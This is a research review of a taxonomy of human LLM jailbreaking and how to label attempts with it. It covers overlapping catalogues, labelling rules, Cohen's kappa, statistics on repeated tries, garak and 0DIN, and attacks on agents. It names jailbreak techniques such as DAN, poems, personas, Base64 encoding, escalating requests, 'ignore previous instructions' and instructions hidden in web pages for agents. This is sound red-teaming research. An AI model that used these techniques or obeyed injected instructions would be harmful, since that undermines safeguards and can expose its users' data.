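A bigger problem is that the catalogues share sources. Both Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used Jailbreak Chat. Rao and colleagues say they took their categories from public sources such as Reddit and Twitter, and Inie and colleagues recruited people active in online jailbreaking circles, including on Twitter. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed may have written prompts that the other researchers collected. Later researchers also borrowed categories from earlier ones. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, drew on all six of the older catalogues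 described above. If everyone looked at the same publicly shared jailbreaks, they would find similar categories even if those categories missed what people do elsewhere.

Some of the agreement is stronger evidence than the rest. Zeng's team took its techniques from social science, so the overlap on persuasion doesn't come from sorting the same prompts. Yu's participants enlisted the model's help in three of their approaches, which is good support for Meta-prompting, a category missing from all three schemes in the table. Both studies that found it questioned or observed people, which supports the argument by Inie's team that qualitative research can pick up what collections of prompts miss.

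In the interviews, participants also explained their reasoning, such as why continuing a story could defeat the security check in it. A collection of prompts would include the altered story but not the explanation, so it can't be used to check what the participants thought. A better test would use attacks whose creators wrote down what they were thinking. Giarrusso and colleagues describe one such dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, whose labels for seven techniques draw on the red-teamers' notes about their rationale and strategy.

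## Labelling and studying attempts with the taxonomy

Few red-teamers write down their reasoning. Most of those Inie and colleagues interviewed had no system for tracking their prompts or the model's answers, although many thought they should have one. A researcher labelling attempts will therefore usually have little more than a log of messages. The study gives no instructions for labelling such a log, so the researcher has to combine its definitions with methods from other labelling studies.

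### Deciding what counts as one attempt

Giarrusso and colleagues labelled whole conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. Damianakis and Psounis label each message of a longer attack separately. Whole conversations suit Inie's taxonomy better, because the Escalating technique exists only across several messages. Annotators can still note the message in which each technique appears, so that someone can count techniques by message later.

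An attempt may also span several conversations. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. In that time a person may rewrite the prompt, regenerate the answer and start over. If every new conversation counts as a new attempt, the data can't show Clean slate, because it consists of moving from one conversation to the next. A workable definition of an attempt is everything one person does in one session towards one goal on one model, with the conversations numbered.

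The researcher should also write down what counts as success before anyone starts labelling. Professional red-teamers in the study looked for ways a model fails, while hobbyists often just wanted it to do what they asked. Some participants wrote the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) themselves, so they knew exactly which rule the model was supposed to follow and could check whether it broke it.

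### Writing rules for the labels

Damianakis and Psounis found that attacks usually combine several techniques, so annotators should be free to apply as many labels as fit. They also need a rule for each borderline case. These would cover the main ones:

| Case | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Stop sequences | Prompt injection if new instructions follow the marker; otherwise Code & encode |
| A setting or character with different rules | World building if the rules change for everyone in the setting; Roleplaying if they change for one character |
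| A polished, professorial prompt | Claim authority only if the writer states or clearly implies a position; otherwise Formal language |
| A command in capital letters | Strong arm attack if it claims power over the filter; Capitalizing if it only adds urgency |
| A role that may also distract the model | Personas, plus Distraction if the role brings an unrelated task with it |
| A search for bias | Socratic questioning only if the stated goal is to expose bias, plus a label for the approach |
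| A repeated or restarted prompt | Scattershot, from the log and never from the text alone |
| A prompt in another human language | Language, with "other" as the technique |

Some of these rules differ from the paper's usage. For example, the paper files the grandmother prompt under Distraction alone, whereas the rule above would give it two labels. The difference matters little as long as the researcher publishes the rules with the results.

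The annotator should copy the words that justify each label, which makes disagreements much easier to settle. Two further labels, "no technique" and "other", are useful. Giarrusso and colleagues used "no technique" for plain requests, which provide a baseline for comparing the techniques. The annotator should add a short description to each "other" label, so that the researcher can define a new technique if similar cases accumulate.

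### Two worked examples

*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes an arcade game in which players try to jailbreak six chatbots. One is a car dealer's assistant, and the player wins by getting it to offer a car for free. Suppose a player asks for a small discount, gets it, asks for a slightly bigger one, and continues until the price reaches zero. The label for this attempt is Escalating, under Persuasion & manipulation. No single message contains a technique, so an annotator who labelled each message separately would write "no technique" every time.

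Another of the six is a children's storyteller that mustn't swear. If a player asks it for a poem in the voice of a foul-mouthed pirate, the attempt needs two labels, Poetry (under Switching genres) and Personas (under Roleplaying). Both strategies belong to Fictionalizing, so the attempt counts once in a table of categories and twice in a table of strategies or techniques. Percentages in the second kind of table can add up to more than 100, and the researcher should say so.

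If the pirate poem works, the labels don't show which of its techniques was responsible. Giarrusso and colleagues therefore reported techniques used alone separately from those used in combination. That is a sensible minimum, but only an experiment that removes one technique at a time could settle the question.

### Checking that two people agree

Inie and colleagues did not measure agreement between annotators, so anyone who uses the taxonomy has to do it. Two people should label the same sample without consulting each other. With several labels per attempt, the simplest approach is to treat each label as a yes-or-no question and calculate Cohen's kappa for it:

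κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people label 100 attempts. Both apply Roleplaying to 20 of them, only the first person applies it to 10, only the second applies it to 5, and neither applies it to the other 65. They agree on 85% of the attempts. They would be expected to agree on 60% by chance (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75), so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

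The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading for a rare label. If two people label 100 attempts, both apply Servile language to the same one, and each also applies it to two that the other doesn't, they agree on 96% of the sample, but kappa is only 0.31. Most of the 35 techniques would probably be rare in a sample that size, so the researcher needs a larger sample or extra examples of the rare ones.

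Annotators may also agree more at one level of the taxonomy than at another. In *AutoPI* (2026), a paper about automated tests for prompt injection, three annotators all labelled one text a plain command but disagreed about which of two subtypes it was. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for categories, strategies and techniques. If annotators agree on strategies but not on techniques, researchers can still draw conclusions about strategies. After the annotators discuss their disagreements and revise the rules, they should test the new rules on a fresh sample, since they will remember the old one.

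A language model can help label a large dataset, but people need to check its labels. Damianakis and Psounis had one label thousands of attacks and identify the words behind each label, and had people verify the process. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in the 91 jailbreaks from their detection test. On average, it found 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when given the researchers' taxonomy. The comparison may be a little unfair, because they asked GPT-5 for the techniques likely to make the model comply, while the annotators had labelled every technique in the conversation. Even so, these rates are too low to use the labels unchecked.

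### Counting repeated tries

One interviewee gave the example of a prompt producing 12 toxic outputs in 100 tries. Even for a single prompt, 100 tries give an imprecise estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20%.

The number of tries also greatly affects whether an attempt succeeds. If each try has a 12% chance of producing a toxic output, the probability that ten independent tries produce at least one is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. A researcher who compared one person's single try with another person's ten could conclude that the second person's technique was six times as effective, when the two were equally good. Given the uncertainty about the 12%, the probability for ten tries could be anywhere from about 52% to 89%.

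When people stop also affects the measured success rate. Inie and colleagues note that attackers have no clear stopping rule and finish when the output is "good enough". Suppose many people use this same prompt, each stops at the first toxic output, and each reports one success divided by their number of tries. Their reports would average about 29%, more than twice the true rate, because those who succeed on the first try each report 100%. Dividing everyone's total successes by everyone's total tries avoids most of this error.

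The record of an attempt should include the number of tries, the number of successes, the reason for stopping, the temperature, the model version and the date. The Scattershot label means very little without the number of tries, since regenerating a response twice would look the same as regenerating it 200 times.

### Two adoptions: garak and 0DIN

garak is a free program that sends a model large numbers of test prompts and checks the answers for failures. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0, which has more than 190 tests, called probes. NVIDIA tags them with several classifications, including the techniques from Inie's study. This is real use of the taxonomy but not independent uptake, because Derczynski and Inie are among garak's authors. The tags also seem to be a later addition. When Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, introduced the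 program, they listed three other schemes for grouping its results.

A garak tag describes what a test's designer built into it, so there is no need to guess from a log. But the tags don't turn the results into success rates for techniques, because those rates would depend on which prompts happen to be in the program. Derczynski and colleagues say it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark. They also warn that grouping the same results differently changes the headline figures.

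garak can also encode, paraphrase or translate a prompt before sending it. A DAN test that goes out in Base64 combines two techniques, so a researcher should record these changes along with the tags. By default the program asks for five answers per prompt. At a true rate of 12%, five answers would include at least one failure only about 47% of the time.

The other adopter is 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* cites the 2023 preprint as its basis. None of the study's authors appears to be involved in it, so its adoption of the scheme is better evidence that outsiders find the scheme useful.

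0DIN's taxonomy file, in a copy from 24 June 2026, keeps all 5 categories and 12 strategies but has 43 techniques. It lists Stop sequences once, under Code & encode, and adds nine entries:

- **Code & encode:** Chaff (stray characters inside keywords), Hex, Morse Code, Unicode, XHTML and Other Encoding
- **Stylizing:** Misspellings
- **Persuasion & manipulation:** Surprise Attack
- **Meta-prompting:** Deceptive Formatting

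Six of the nine are ways of disguising text, so the original list seems to have had the most gaps there. The placement of Deceptive Formatting is odd, since 0DIN describes it as "a prompt injection in the most pure sense" but puts it under a different strategy and category.

The file also contains errors. Five strategies carry the description of another strategy:

| Strategy in the file | Whose description it has |
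|---|---|
| Stylizing | Socratic questioning |
| Socratic questioning | Scattershot |
| Scattershot | Roleplaying |
| Switching genres | Stylizing |
| World building | Switching genres |

An annotator who followed these descriptions would label a search for bias as Stylizing, and a model that plays a character as Scattershot.

Some technique definitions have also changed, and these changes are harder to notice. 0DIN uses "Give examples" for asking the model to supply examples, which makes it nearly identical to 0DIN's "Ask for examples". It also gives "Reverse psychology" its everyday meaning, and uses "Surprise Attack" for avoiding words that might trigger a filter, which is not what the term meant in the preprint. Researchers should therefore say whose definitions they used, and check labels from the two versions before combining them.

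### Research that applies the taxonomy

Researchers cite the study fairly often, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to code a set of attempts with the taxonomy's 35 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis came closest by translating the taxonomy, entry by entry, into their own labels. They found two possible pairs of labels for Strong arm attack and judged Servile language unclear. Their work is a useful test of the definitions by two outside readers, but they labelled the taxonomy's entries rather than attacks.

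Hacc-Man could have supplied suitable data. Valentim and colleagues write that the earlier taxonomy mainly reflects people with extensive technical knowledge, and they wanted to see how other people approach the task. Players give their age, gender and experience with language models, then choose a chatbot. The game stores their prompts, including failed ones, which people rarely post online. The researchers planned to categorise the players' strategies, track them over time and make the dataset public. The 2024 paper describes the game but contains no coded results.

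The design would limit what such results could show. The six challenges differ in task and instructions and run on three different models, so a strategy might do well in one challenge for any of these reasons. The game also detects a win by comparing the chatbot's answer with a list of valid solutions, so it could miss a success in unexpected words. Someone could still count which techniques the public tries, which the interviews couldn't establish.

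Inie seems to have moved on to other subjects. Tech Policy Press' short profile, *Nanna Inie*, describes Inie's most recent research focus as the cognitive cost of using generative AI in knowledge work.

### Do techniques date sooner than strategies?

Inie and colleagues write that techniques often become outdated sooner than strategies. To some extent this has to be true, because a strategy works for as long as any one of its techniques does. The strategies Emulations and Re-storying have only one technique each, so neither can outlast its technique unless someone adds another.

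Prompt injection supports the claim. There were early doubts about how long it would last, but Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly since late 2025 that it can be contained but not solved.

According to PC Gamer's *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build...*, researchers found in November 2025 that harmful requests rewritten as poems still got past the safeguards of major models. DAN, which the interviewees already knew, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations in the study by Giarrusso and colleagues, but the study tested a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the best ones.

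Exact prompts, which are more specific than anything in the table, probably date fastest. Companies can block a particular wording once it is public, but "ask for it as a poem" covers an unlimited number of wordings. Inie's team may be right about narrow techniques such as Ignore previous instructions and wrong about broad ones such as Poetry or Personas. Testing this would require running the same labelled attempts on successive models, with the same number of tries each time.

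### Agents, images, audio and automated attacks

The interviews were about people typing to a chatbot. Many models now work as agents, which read web pages and emails and take actions with other software. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page for an agent to read. Inie's definition of prompt injection could cover this, but the taxonomy has no place to record where the text came from. The taxonomy is also built around attackers who see the model's answers. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't regenerate the response or escalate the request gradually.

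A successful attack on a chatbot makes it write something, but a successful attack on an agent may make it act, for example by sending a private file to a stranger. The person harmed is often the agent's own user. Inie and colleagues separate harm to the person prompting from harm to others, but in their list of harms, not in the taxonomy. A researcher who studies agents should add columns for the source of the text, the action that followed and the person it affected.

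None of the 35 techniques is specific to images or sound, although garak now has tests for both. When an image or recording contains a readable instruction, Damianakis and Psounis label the words and record the medium separately, a rule that would also work for Inie's taxonomy. Attacks that make tiny changes to an image or sound without adding a readable instruction fall outside their classification and would fall outside Inie's too.

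Automated attacks pose a different problem because a program that tries thousands of strings has no reasoning to report, unlike the people Inie's team interviewed. Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that relied mainly on machine-discovered strings under a separate label, Automatic Attacks. Of these 51 attacks, 12 succeeded, a higher rate than for any of their seven families. Other programs write text that looks human. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which people had got a chatbot to misbehave, and its messages drew toxic output from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0% to 26.7%. Annotators could label such messages by their wording, as long as they also record that a program wrote them.

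An automated tester can also use a taxonomy to choose what to try next, but Inie's would need rewriting first. The tester in *AutoPI* needs every entry at the lowest level to have a definition and to describe how the attacker builds the text. The entries also must not overlap, so that the tester can credit each success to one entry. Inie's taxonomy does not define Ask for examples. It includes Changing temperature, which does not change the text, and it lists Stop sequences twice.
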